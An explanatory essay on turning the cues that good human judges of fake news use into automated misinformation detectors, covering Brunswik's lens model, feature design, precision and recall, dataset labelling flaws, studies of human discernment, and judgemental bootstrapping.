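# Can the cues that good human judges of fake news use be turned into automated misinformation detectors?

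## What does it take to turn a human cue into a detector?

Fake news detection uses computers to sort false news from true. Fact-checkers at more than 300 organisations worldwide do this sorting by hand, but people post far more than these organisations can check. Platforms such as Facebook therefore use software to flag doubtful posts. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes how they train this software partly on fact-checkers' past verdicts. Some other people are also fairly good at spotting false news. They notice that a claim is implausible, the writing is careless, the picture looks odd, or nobody else has the story. If a program could measure and combine these signs, it might classify news similarly, and cover far more of it than people can.

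Fake news is false or misleading content presented as news. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include intent. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, define it as false information that someone spreads deliberately to deceive. Lutz, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *Which linguistic cues make people fall for fake news?*, require only that an article be verifiably false and potentially misleading. The looser definition suits detection better because a program has access to the article but not to the writer's motives. The program tries to predict veracity, meaning whether a news item or claim is true or false.

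### From a hunch to a number

Suppose a reader sees the headline "SHOCKING: Doctors Admit Kitchen Spice Reverses Diabetes in Nine Days" in her feed and doubts it because, she says, it "shouts". The shouting is a cue, meaning anything a person takes as a sign that a news item is true or false.

Before a program can detect "it shouts", someone has to define shouting. It could mean capital letters, exclamation marks or words like "shocking", and if it means capitals, someone has to decide whether NASA counts. Even much plainer observations need defining. *Credibility Signals* (2018), an unfinished draft from volunteers in the Credible Web Community Group at W3C, the body that sets web standards, gives the example of article length, which could be measured in words, bytes or characters, with or without the title. The group writes each observation as a plain sentence with blanks in it. For the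 headline, that might be: "Leaving out acronyms, the share of words in [headline] written wholly in capitals is [number]." The headline has ten words, one of them in capitals, so the number is 0.1.

A feature is a number like this, computed from data and given to a program as input. Many cues need a yes-or-no answer instead. A credibility signal is a cue defined precisely enough for an annotator or a model to mark it present or absent, and some detectors have a language model check for each signal on a list.

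Most features of wording come from counting. Lutz and colleagues used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, whose dictionary sorts more than 4,500 words into categories such as positive emotion ("love", "nice") and tentativeness ("maybe", "perhaps"). A cue's value is the share of a text's words that fall in its category. They also measured complexity with the Gunning-Fog index, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and longer words. These methods are fast and repeatable but crude. For example, the program counts the "nice" in "not nice" as a positive emotion word.

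A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a class, here true or false news. A simple one multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has three features for the headline: the share of capitals (0.1), whether the story fails to name any doctor (1 for yes), and whether no other outlet carries it (1 for yes). With made-up weights of 8, 1 and 1.5, and a starting value of −2, the sum is

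8 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 − 2 = 1.3

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−1.3), turns this into a probability of 0.79 that the story is false. If the cut-off is 0.5, the classifier flags the story.

A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the classifier's outputs match people's true-or-false labels on a set of stories as closely as possible. The developers then test the classifier on labelled stories they held back. Large neural networks, including language models, learn their own features from raw text. This often makes them more accurate, but it also makes it much harder to tell which cues they rely on.

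### What people use and what tracks truth

The reader's doubt about capitals could be well founded or just a prejudice. The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave this distinction its standard form in the lens model, which he developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge who wants to know something she cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence. She has only cues, each an imperfect indicator, and sees the hidden fact through them as if through a lens.

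Every cue then has two separate relationships. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is in fact associated with the hidden fact, here veracity. Cue use is how strongly it influences the judgement. Psychologists usually measure both as correlations, and they measure the judge's accuracy as the correlation between her judgements and the truth. (Brunswik's own term for validity was "ecological validity". Most psychologists now use that phrase for how closely an experiment resembles real life, a drift that Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object to in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*.)

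One common version of the model, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, is a pair of weighted sums over the same cues, x₁, x₂ and so on:

veracity = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

judgement = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + error

The b weights describe how the cues relate to whether a story is fake, while the c weights describe how the judge uses them. Because cues overlap (stories written in a shouting style may also tend to leave out names), each weight measures what a cue adds once the others are included, which can differ from the cue's validity on its own. Researchers in the 1960s built on these two sets of weights to derive the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts due to the task and parts due to the judge.

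The weight people give a cue need not match the cue's validity. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) noted that people may make little or no use of a cue with considerable validity. They may also rely on a cue more than its validity warrants, which he thought probably happened in many social stereotypes.

People trust photographs too much when judging whether a claim is true. Brashier and Marsh's *Judging Truth* describes experiments in which people read claims such as "The first windmills were built in Persia", some of them next to a photo of a windmill in a nondescript field. The photo was no evidence of where the first windmills were built, but it made people more inclined to call the claim true. People also find repeated claims more believable. In ordinary life that is a decent rule, because the true version of a fact tends to come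 up more often than any particular false version, but it fails when someone repeats a falsehood on purpose. A cue's validity therefore depends on the environment in which it is used.

A cue can also help a detector without helping people. In *That's Fake News!* (2021), Spezzano, Shrestha and colleagues gave students headlines with a rating of each publisher's political bias, on a seven-step scale from extreme left to extreme right. The rating improved an automated detector but not the students' judgements. The students may have ignored the rating or used it badly.

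Asking people what they look for yields only candidate cues for a detector. The same goes for the many experiments on what makes a post seem credible. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of these experiments, covers cues like the badge on a verified account. If a cue raises perceived credibility, that is evidence that people use it, but not that it predicts whether a post is true. The choice of training labels matters for the same reason. A classifier trained on veracity labels approximates the b weights, while one trained on people's judgements approximates the c weights and learns the windmill mistake too.

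The distinction also applies to language models as judges. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) presents a benchmark that separately measures whether a model can identify a relevant cue and how much that cue affects its choice. A model may correctly identify which of two sources has the better record, yet barely change its decision when the experimenters swap the records.

### Five tests for a cue

A content cue is found in the item itself, such as its wording or the claim it makes. A context cue lies outside the item's text, such as the publisher's record, other coverage, or the pattern of sharing. One way to tell them apart, adapted from a test the W3C group uses to sort its signals, is to imagine the same words on a different website. The diabetes headline would still have its capitals, but the publisher's history would be different.

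Cues of both kinds have to pass five tests before they are much use in a detector.

1. Someone can state it. "It shouts" turns into a rule about capitals without much loss. "No doctor talks like that" is harder, and a reader may be right about it without being able to explain what she noticed.
2. A program can measure it from available data. Capitals are there in the headline. Finding out whether other outlets have the story takes a search of the day's news, and for a story ten minutes old there may be nothing to find even if it is true.
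3. It tracks truth. False stories have to show the cue more often than true ones do, or less often. How sure people feel about it doesn't count.
4. It holds on new material. Capitals might separate true from false among health stories and be useless for celebrity gossip, where true stories shout as well.
5. It survives imitation. Whoever wrote the diabetes headline can delete "SHOCKING" in a second.

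The closest precedent for these tests is the W3C group's list of things to consider when choosing signals. It asks whether independent observers arrive at the same value, whether the signal correlates with accuracy, how much that correlation depends on culture, period and subject, and how "gameable" the signal is. To limit gaming, the group suggests penalising features that are disproportionately useful to attackers, such as a plea to share the post, and rewarding features that are disproportionately hard for them to produce, such as journalistic language. The reasoning still looks right, but journalistic language is no longer a good example, because a language model can now write passable journalistic prose at almost no cost. The group also warns of "friendly fire" against legitimate publishers. For example, a detector that penalises careless writing will penalise a small local paper whose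 stories are accurate but full of language mistakes because it has no copy editor.

The tests conflict. Capitals are easy to describe and measure, and they are easy to fake for much the same reason. A ten-year record of accurate reporting is hard to fake, but a program needs a lot of outside data to use it.

### Keeping score

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 stories, of which 100 are false.

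| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False stories | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| True stories | 60 | 840 | 900 |

The 60 true stories the detector flagged are false positives, and the 40 false stories it missed are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (60 + 840) / 1,000, or 0.90. A program that passed every story without checking it would also score 0.90.

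Precision is the share of flagged stories that are false, here 60 out of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of false stories that the classifier caught, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55, and it is low whenever either one is low. The same calculation for the true stories gives an F1 of 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.74, so the true and false classes count equally however many stories each contains. The program that passes everything gets an F1 of 0 for the false class and 0.95 for the true class, for a macro F1 of 0.47.

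Whether false alarms or missed misinformation matter more depends on what happens after a detector flags content. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that a platform that acts on flags without human review may prefer high precision, even if it misses a lot, while one with human moderators can accept more false alarms to get higher recall.

Precision also depends heavily on how common false stories are. If only 10 of the 1,000 stories were false and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 6 and wrongly flag 66, and its precision would drop to 0.08. Researchers often test on collections that are half false, but Brashier and Marsh note that most of what people come across in daily life is true. A classifier that scores well in these tests can therefore raise a great many false alarms in use.

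### Four datasets and where their labels come from

Four datasets recur in this research. Two of them make up FakeNewsNet, a repository that Shu and colleagues assembled. Its PolitiFact part has 432 false and 624 true articles, mostly about politics, labeled by journalists and subject experts at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Its GossipCop part has 5,323 false and 16,817 true entertainment stories. The false stories are those that GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news, rated below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the true stories come from the entertainment site E! Online.

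Pérez-Rosas and colleagues built the other two datasets for *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017). FakeNewsAMT starts from 240 genuine news excerpts on six subjects, taken from mainstream American sites. For each excerpt, a worker hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote a false version on the same topic and at the same length. Celebrity consists of 500 articles about famous people, half of them false. According to *SGG* (2020), a paper on detection, these articles come directly from the web, mainly from magazines such as *People* and *Radar Online*.

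Article-level labels come from checking each story, while publisher-level labels give every story its publisher's rating. Publisher-level labels take much less work, and they can also be defended on principle. *FakeNewsLab* (2021) quotes the view that fake news is defined by "the intent and processes of the publisher". But unreliable sites run plenty of true stories, and reliable ones make mistakes.

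Article-level labels also have faults. When the page a fact-checker had reviewed was gone, Shu and colleagues used an archived copy or an automated web search for the closest match. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had to fit many fact-checkers' verdicts into a few categories, and counted "half true" as misinformation. Verdicts also go out of date. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. PolitiFact later withdrew its original ruling and called the claim "widely disputed".

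Publisher-level labels do more serious damage, though, because a classifier can score well just by recognising the publisher. Brunswik had a similar complaint about the rat experiments of his day, as Holleman and colleagues recount. If the food is always behind the black door, door colour predicts food perfectly in the laboratory but is of very little use to the rat anywhere else. GossipCop has this problem because all its true items come from E! Online, so any quirk of that site's house style indicates truth only within the dataset. FakeNewsAMT avoids publisher-level labels but has a version of the same flaw. Professional journalists wrote the true items and paid online workers wrote the false ones, so a classifier that has learned to tell those two groups apart will appear to detect lies.

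## Which cues do people who judge news correctly use?

Copying human cues only makes sense if people are good at judging news, and on average they are fairly good. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Most of the false items came from fact-checking sites. Of the 303 estimates of discernment (how much more accurate people rated true news than false news), 298 were above zero.

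Pfänder and Altay measured discernment as Cohen's d, which is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The pooled value was 1.12, which is large for psychology. If the ratings of true and false items formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would put about 71 percent of the ratings on the correct side, which is well above chance but far from reliable. For 22 of the papers, they also had each participant's answers, and about 80 percent of those participants rated true news higher than false news.

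People were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32). Discernment, the gap between how often people accept true stories and how often they accept false ones, doesn't capture this difference. If one group accepts 50 percent of true stories and 20 percent of false ones, and another accepts 80 percent and 50 percent, both have a gap of 30 points, but the first group is far more suspicious. This matters for cues because someone who treats every exclamation mark as a warning will reject more true news as well as more false news.

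Some of this skill may not come from reading cues. Pfänder and Altay cannot rule out that people do well partly because fact-checkers have already checked the stories, so some participants may have remembered that a story was false.

### Why some studies find little better than guessing

Single studies often report accuracy between 50 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Average discernment across studies implies higher accuracy, and the answer format explains only a little of the difference. Discernment averaged 1.28 in studies with a four-point scale and 0.91 in studies with a yes-or-no question, but even 0.91 corresponds to roughly 70 percent correct answers if people err equally often on true and false items.

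The choice of news probably matters more. Three American papers in the meta-analysis used newly published headlines from news outlets instead of items from fact-checkers' archives. Discernment in these papers was below average, and participants tended to believe too much. Fact-checkers presumably pick claims that already look suspicious, so new headlines would include more false ones that don't.

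Researchers also withhold information from participants and count unsure answers as errors. In *A Study of Fake News Reading and Annotating in Social Media Context* (Simko, Racsko and colleagues, 2021), 44 Slovak high-school pupils judged articles without seeing who wrote or published them. The pupils were right 56 percent of the time if "can't tell" counts as wrong, and 64 percent if those answers are left out. For eight of the 50 articles, at least three-quarters of the pupils who gave an opinion were wrong. A few articles like these can lower average accuracy in any study that uses a short list.

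### Titles, pictures and excerpts

Spezzano and colleagues came closest to linking particular cues with accuracy. In their study, 175 psychology students each judged 18 items, drawn from 16 real and 16 false articles in FakeNewsNet, and explained each verdict. The researchers varied which elements the students saw, then gave a classifier the same elements. The shares of correct verdicts were as follows:

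| Elements available | Students | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excerpt from the text | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Title and publisher's political bias | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Title and image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Title, image and bias | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The students typically finished the survey in about 28 minutes, so few of them could have looked much up. Adding the image to the title and bias rating raised their accuracy from 0.56 to 0.62, a statistically significant gain. The study had no condition with the title alone, so the title's own contribution to accuracy is unknown.

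To find out what the students had relied on, the researchers coded 320 of their explanations, half from the title-and-image condition and half from the excerpt condition. Explanations that mentioned the picture accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones. Students wrote, for example, that a picture looked photoshopped or seemed neutral.

Answers were wrong more often when people explained them by referring to the person in the story. A typical explanation was "Sounds like something the Clintons would do." This cue fails because someone inventing a story about a politician will naturally make the politician act in character.

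The pattern was less clear with excerpts. Opinions about the person misled students again, but accuracy had no clear relation to the other common reasons: how professional the writing was, whether the story was plausible, and whether it fitted what the student already believed. Spezzano and colleagues report no significance tests for any of these patterns, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that led to their judgments.

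The students considered a calm tone, statistics and quotations marks of professional writing. Spezzano and colleagues checked all three against the articles in the dataset. Real articles averaged 2.76 quotations and false ones 1.61. But real articles were not calmer on average, and they did not contain more numbers, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for statistics. Of the three cues, only quotations had any validity in this collection, and several students cited them as their reason for believing a false story.

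### The same elements as features

The classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one in the diabetes example. For titles and excerpts, Spezzano and colleagues used word-category counts and readability scores. For images, they used measures of blur and noise, the emotions that Microsoft's software detected in any faces, and ten numbers condensed from the output of an image-recognition network. They kept the 30 most useful features for each kind of text and the 10 most useful for images. They split 384 articles, half of them false, into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

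The classifier beat the students in every condition, by 16 to 25 points. I'm wary of generalizing from this result to machines and people in general.

 

Before each test, the classifier was trained on about 345 labelled articles from the same collection, while the students got no examples or feedback. The students did have years of experience reading news, and Spezzano and colleagues accept that no fair comparison is possible. They also don't report whether they chose the best features separately for each round of training. If they chose them once, using all 384 articles, the classifier's scores are somewhat too high.

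The classifier also relied partly on cues that people would be unlikely to name. Spezzano and colleagues examined its mistakes with LIME, a method that estimates which features drove a single prediction. In the title-and-image condition, it wrongly flagged real stories whose titles had few parentheses, dashes, negations and words referring to men. It missed false stories whose titles had few exclamation marks and few words about religion, death or sex. Students also mentioned exclamation marks as a cue, but not parentheses.

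The researchers then tested whether people and the classifier misjudge the same articles. They counted an article as a human mistake if 60 percent or fewer of the students who judged it were right. The classifier also misjudged 37.5 percent of these articles in the title-and-image condition and 38.1 percent in the excerpt condition. Spezzano and colleagues conclude that a detector could correct most human mistakes.

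That conclusion is too hopeful. The classifier was wrong on 22 percent of all articles with titles and images and on 29 percent with excerpts, so if its errors were unrelated to people's, the overlap should have been about 22 and 29 percent. The articles that fool people may therefore be harder than average for the classifier too. But the numbers are tiny, since with 32 articles in the survey, 38.1 percent can only mean 8 out of 21. A student who always followed the classifier would also make its errors, including on articles that people get right.

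### What accurate readers do differently

Simko and colleagues recorded where school students looked as they read posts in an imitation Facebook feed. The students first browsed the feed for 12 minutes without knowing that the study was about fake news. They then had another 12 minutes to judge the same posts, and could open the full article behind each one.

The most accurate quarter of the pupils spent less time on headings than the least accurate quarter (2.0 versus 2.9 seconds per post), and the difference was statistically significant. They spent longer on the full articles (about 7 versus 5 minutes during the judging round). Accurate pupils also tended to rate fewer articles. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at pictures.

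This evidence is weak because each group had only 11 pupils, and an eye tracker shows where someone looked but not what she noticed there. Long reading may just be a sign of effort. In contrast, Spezzano and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Wojdynski and colleagues (2019) in which people who looked longer at headlines, bylines and timestamps were better at telling real news from fake. The Slovak posts had no bylines, which might account for some of the difference between the two results.

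More reflective people seem to be better at spotting false news. In *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave American undergraduates 12 full-length articles and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In both studies, with 292 and 357 participants, higher scorers on the test were better at recognising false articles but no better at recognising real ones.

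Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that readers who think analytically notice formatting, grammar and writing style, but they call this speculative and didn't measure it. Analytic thinking is a trait of the reader, so a detector cannot use it as a feature of an article, but it helps to identify whose cues are worth studying.

The researchers also labelled all the articles with the names of trusted outlets, such as NPR, for some participants and distrusted outlets for others. This made little difference to accuracy, except that less reflective participants in the larger study recognised real news better when it carried a trusted name. Because the names were unrelated to whether an article was true, the experiment measures how much people use the source, not how much a genuine source would help them.

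Simko and colleagues gave their 50 articles to seven professional fact-checkers, with no time limit, and the fact-checkers were right 69 percent of the time. Nearly all of their advantage over the pupils was on true articles, where the fact-checkers scored 79 percent and the pupils 58 percent. On false articles, the fact-checkers scored 58 percent and the pupils 55 percent.

The fact-checkers said they looked for judgemental or emotional language, verifiable dates and statistics, and topics that often recur in false stories. They most wanted to know the author and publisher and to be able to search the web, as they would at work. Cues in the text apparently helped even these specialists identify false stories only slightly better than chance.

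### Cues that researchers planted

Preston, Anderson and colleagues (2021, *Detecting fake news on Facebook*) asked 87 people in the UK to rate three true and three false posts and explain their ratings. People who scored higher on an emotional intelligence questionnaire, which covered attention to emotions and empathy, did better at the task. People with a university education also did better, but they scored higher on emotional intelligence too, so it is hard to say which of the two mattered.

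People who firmly rejected the false posts mentioned emotive language, missing data, an unofficial source, an opinionated tone and poor graphs. Some also said that a post contradicted what they knew about climate change. People who firmly accepted the false posts mentioned personal experience, agreement with the argument, and the sense that the post exposed a hidden problem. Some also found a graph persuasive, so people in both groups used graphs as a cue.

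Preston and colleagues put many of the cues behind these reasons into the posts themselves. They wrote the false posts with emotive language and no credible references, and attributed them to pages with names like "Have your say". They wrote the true posts in neutral language with credible sources. The study therefore shows that some people use these cues, but it doesn't show that false news in general has them, so the reasons are not a ready-made list of features for a detector.

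Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, by contrast, kept the style of true and false items alike. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, write a false version of each of ten genuine South African news articles without changing the tone or overall length. In one false version, invented "senior government insiders" attributed a police commissioner's accusations to a personal grudge.

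The 89 participants, 56 of them South African, showed no discernment, rating the false versions slightly more credible than the true ones (3.37 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis's average, because the meta-analysis excludes most studies with invented or altered false items. But it shows that the average may depend heavily on false news that looks false.

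After each verdict, participants picked the cues that had influenced them. South Africans relied more on their own knowledge, and they picked knowledge of the topic equally often when they were right and when they were wrong (15.5 percent each). Participants from other countries relied more on writing quality, which they picked less often when they were right (22.1 percent) than when they were wrong (26.9 percent). The gap was wider for emotional tone (4.8 percent against 11.0 percent).

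Participants from abroad used plausibility and logical coherence more when they judged correctly (20.0 percent) than when they judged incorrectly (11.7 percent). This is weak evidence that the cue helps, because there were only 33 of these participants and the figures for South Africans were 9.4 and 10.3 percent.

One cue, an automated sentiment score, did separate the two sets of articles. It was positive on average for the true articles and slightly negative for the false ones, but readers' ratings didn't follow it. In lens model terms, the cue had some validity in these 20 articles, and people made little use of it.

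### What people say they check

People's judgement looks better in surveys of their habits. In *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News*, Battista, Lanciano and Curci (2025) asked 329 Italians which of 17 criteria they used to decide that news is true, and which they used to decide that it is false. Respondents chose consistent content (65 versus 41 percent), confirmation in other sources (64 versus 36 percent), a reliable source (61 versus 40 percent) and references to scientific studies (57 versus 26 percent) more often for true news than for false news. Only 14 percent said they used their own emotions to recognise false news.

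Battista and colleagues also report that 88 percent, or 291 people, used unusual and superfluous details to recognise false news. But their statistical comparison for this criterion counts only 214 choices for true and false news together. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the 88 percent figure is best ignored.

The survey did not test whether anyone judged news correctly, and people's reported habits may differ from what they do. Nearly two-thirds of the Italians said they looked for confirmation elsewhere. In the study by Schlippe and colleagues, participants from abroad picked double-checking with other news at a rate of only 5.5 percent in right answers and 4.1 percent in wrong ones. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is large enough to make the survey a poor guide to behaviour.

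People also say that the source matters a great deal, yet Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in discernment between studies that showed the source and studies that did not. One possible reason is that the source often adds little to what readers can already tell from the headline. For example, a reader who already doubts a bizarre claim learns little from seeing that it comes from an unfamiliar website.

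### Which cues make people more accurate

People who judge news correctly may mention a cue that didn't help them. Few of these studies ran the better test, which is to give people the cue, or teach them to use it, and see whether their judgments improve.

The image in Spezzano and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of a helpful cue, but other studies give it little support. In the meta-analysis, discernment was practically the same in studies that showed headlines with pictures and in those that showed headlines alone. Those studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the experiment, but a six-point gain among students at one university is weak evidence on its own.

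An earlier pilot study, *How Do People Decide Political News Credibility?* (Spezzano and Winiecki, 2020), collected 187 judgements from 17 students. They were right 53 percent of the time and often gave little more than a hunch as their reason. Meanwhile, two sociology students had written a codebook of cues such as "clickbait", which covered vague details, exaggerated titles and pictures that did not match the title. Winiecki, a sociologist, took the same survey using the codebook and got 68 percent right.

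This is encouraging but only suggestive, because Winiecki was one person, had more experience than the students, and had already gone over the same news items while refining the codebook. Some codebook entries would also be little help to a program. For example, the definition of "plausible" includes "looks believable" and "intuition", which don't explain how a person reaches that judgment.

The evidence for training is stronger. Spezzano and colleagues cite Guess and colleagues (2020), who helped people in the United States and India tell true news from false with a media literacy lesson that included how to look for problems in headlines. But Pfänder and Altay warn that some interventions of this kind reduce belief in false news but also increase doubt about true news. A detector built on the same warning signs could likewise flag more true news as false.

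The table sets out the evidence for each family of cues.

| Cue family | Do people say they use it? | Does it go with correct answers? | Does it improve accuracy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Yes, students and fact-checkers | Yes in Spezzano and colleagues; no difference in viewing time in Simko and colleagues | Up from 0.56 to 0.62 in one experiment; no difference across studies in the meta-analysis |
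| Writing style and tone | Yes, especially fact-checkers | Yes where Preston and colleagues planted it; no clear link with excerpts; slightly more common in wrong answers about AI-written news | Part of a codebook that one expert used to reach 68 percent |
| Quotations, data and details | Yes; 57 percent of Italians look for scientific references in true news | Mixed; real articles had more quotations, but quotations and graphs also persuaded people of false stories | No direct test |
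| Plausibility and own knowledge | Yes, very often | Mixed; plausibility helped readers from abroad but not South Africans | No direct test |
| Opinion of the person in the story | Yes, among students judging political news | No, it went with wrong answers | No direct test |
| Source | Yes; 61 percent of Italians for true news | Unclear; fact-checkers missed it when it was absent | No gain from a bias rating, and none across studies from showing the source |
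| Confirmation elsewhere | Yes; 64 percent of Italians for true news | Only slightly more common in right answers in Schlippe and colleagues | No direct test in these studies |

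## Can a machine learn from good judges who cannot explain their judgements?

People often judge a headline correctly without being able to say how. In *Wordless Wisdom*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2024) showed 327 American adults 40 headlines each. Half the headlines were true, and all had photographs but no publisher's name. Participants rated each headline from 1 (high confidence false) to 6 (high confidence true). They put 76 percent of the fake headlines in the false half of the scale and 65 percent of the true ones in the true half, so about 70 percent of their ratings were right.

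After each rating, participants picked the strategy they had used from a list.

| Strategy | What it meant | Share of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | Nothing but a guess | 36% |
| Intuition | A hunch, held with some confidence, that the person could not explain | 27% |
| Familiarity | A feeling of having met this news before | 15% |
| Prior knowledge | Knowledge of the general topic | 15% |
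| Rule | A rule that the person could state if asked | 6% |
| Other | None of these | 2% |

Guesses and intuition made up 63 percent of the ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues treat both as signs of tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot easily put into words.

Guesses can be evidence of knowledge. This reasoning comes from experiments in which people study strings of letters, such as MVXRT, that follow hidden rules, and then sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that don't. Someone who had learned nothing would do no better than chance. If people beat chance on the answers they call guesses, they must have learned something they aren't reporting. Psychologists call this the guessing criterion.

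The headline ratings met this criterion, since participants still rated true headlines 0.74 points higher than fake ones on the six-point scale when they said they were guessing. When they said they were using a rule, the gap was 1.25 points. Rules seem to have worked better than guesses, but people hardly ever used them.

### What the self-reports leave open

Nobody checked whether the participants were unable to explain their judgements. "Guess" may often have meant "not sure", since 61 percent of the ratings that people called guesses were a 3 or a 4, the two least confident answers. Someone who found a headline slightly sensational could have given that as a reason, but she may have thought it too weak to count as a rule.

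The instructions may have made this worse. Their only example of a rule, about italic and underlined headlines, was contradictory. Italics usually meant true news at the start of the example and false news at the end. Participants could reasonably have concluded that a rule had to be equally mechanical. They also had to choose only one strategy per headline, even if they had used several.

Some of the apparent intuition may be faded memory. The study took place in March 2023, and most of the headlines were from 2022. A participant who half remembered a debunking might call her answer a hunch, and no program could find its basis in the headline.

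So 63 percent is probably too high an estimate of how much of the skill people cannot put into words. But it would have to be far too high for a list of stated cues to cover most of what people do. The list would probably also consist mostly of warning signs, because participants reported using a rule about twice as often for fake headlines (489 times) as for true ones (246 times). People seem to find it harder to explain what makes a true story look true.

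### Fitting an equation to a judge

A developer could collect good judges' verdicts and ignore their reasons. Judgemental bootstrapping does this by fitting a regression to a judge's past answers and using the equation in place of the judge. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) traces the idea to the 1920s. Frederick Winslow Taylor had studied manual jobs systematically to improve how they were done, and in 1923 Wallace concluded that one could also study jobs that involve thinking.

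For news, a good judge might rate 200 stories for how likely they are to be false. A program would compute the same features for every story, such as the share of capitals and the number of quotations. The regression would then find the weights that come closest to reproducing her ratings, which are the c weights of the lens model, and the resulting equation could rate new stories. This can be done without knowing which of the 200 stories are true.

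Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that an equation fitted to a judge's ratings is often more accurate than the judge. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. All 861 patients had a known diagnosis. The psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses on average, while the equations fitted to those ratings correlated 0.31. The equations still did better on the whole when Goldberg fitted them to a small set of patients and tested them on the rest.

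The lens model equation shows where the improvement comes from:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- R_e is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It depends on the task and not on the judge.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own answers. It is 1 if she applies the same weights every time.
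- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums fail to predict: the unexplained part of the truth and the unexplained part of her judgements. It is above zero if she knows something useful that the weighted sums miss.

For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first half of the equation gives 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24. The second half gives 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. They add up to 0.29, which differs from the measured 0.28 only because of rounding.

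The fitted model applies its weights with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1. The second half of the equation is then zero, and the model's accuracy is G × R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Replacing the psychologist with the model adds 0.07 to accuracy through consistency, but subtracts 0.05 because the model can't express some of her useful knowledge.

The gain exists because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted judge may rate the same case differently on Tuesday than on Monday, and this random variation makes her less accurate. A regression fitted to hundreds of ratings captures the pattern they share, and the random errors mostly cancel out.

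Goldberg's improvement was small, but later research points the same way. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks and found a mean accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of those people. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models had a larger advantage over people where there was an objective standard than where the standard was subjective or a test score. This is fairly encouraging for judging veracity, at least for plain factual claims, which can be checked against an objective standard.

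Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even random weights can beat real judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. If he is right, most of what an expert contributes is knowing which cues matter and whether each one counts for or against. Her exact weights, which she would find hardest to put into words, may add little.

### Missing cues and shared mistakes

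Bootstrapping can recover the weights that a judge gives to cues but is unable to state, provided that someone has turned those cues into features. Goldberg's regression used the same 11 scores that the psychologists saw, so it included every cue available to them. A news reader sees a headline and a photograph, and nobody can say exactly what she is responding to, so a model's features may leave out cues that she uses.

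Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that this is a real problem. C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the values of the cues, and 0.13 when people had to work out the cues for themselves, as news readers do. Karelaia and Hogarth think that judges in the second kind of task were using information that the researchers had left out of their equations. If a model of a news reader used only word counts, it would presumably miss much of her skill for this reason.

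A neural network wouldn't need a list of features, but it would probably need far more verdicts than a regression does. Developers would also find it hard to tell whether it had learned the judge's insight or her prejudices.

The prejudices matter because bootstrapping removes only random error. Suppose a judge trusts any story with a photograph, like the people who believed the claim about Persian windmills. Her equation will give photographs a positive weight and apply it to every story, including those where she would have overlooked the picture. In the lens model equation, this mistaken weight lowers G, and perfect consistency does not raise it.

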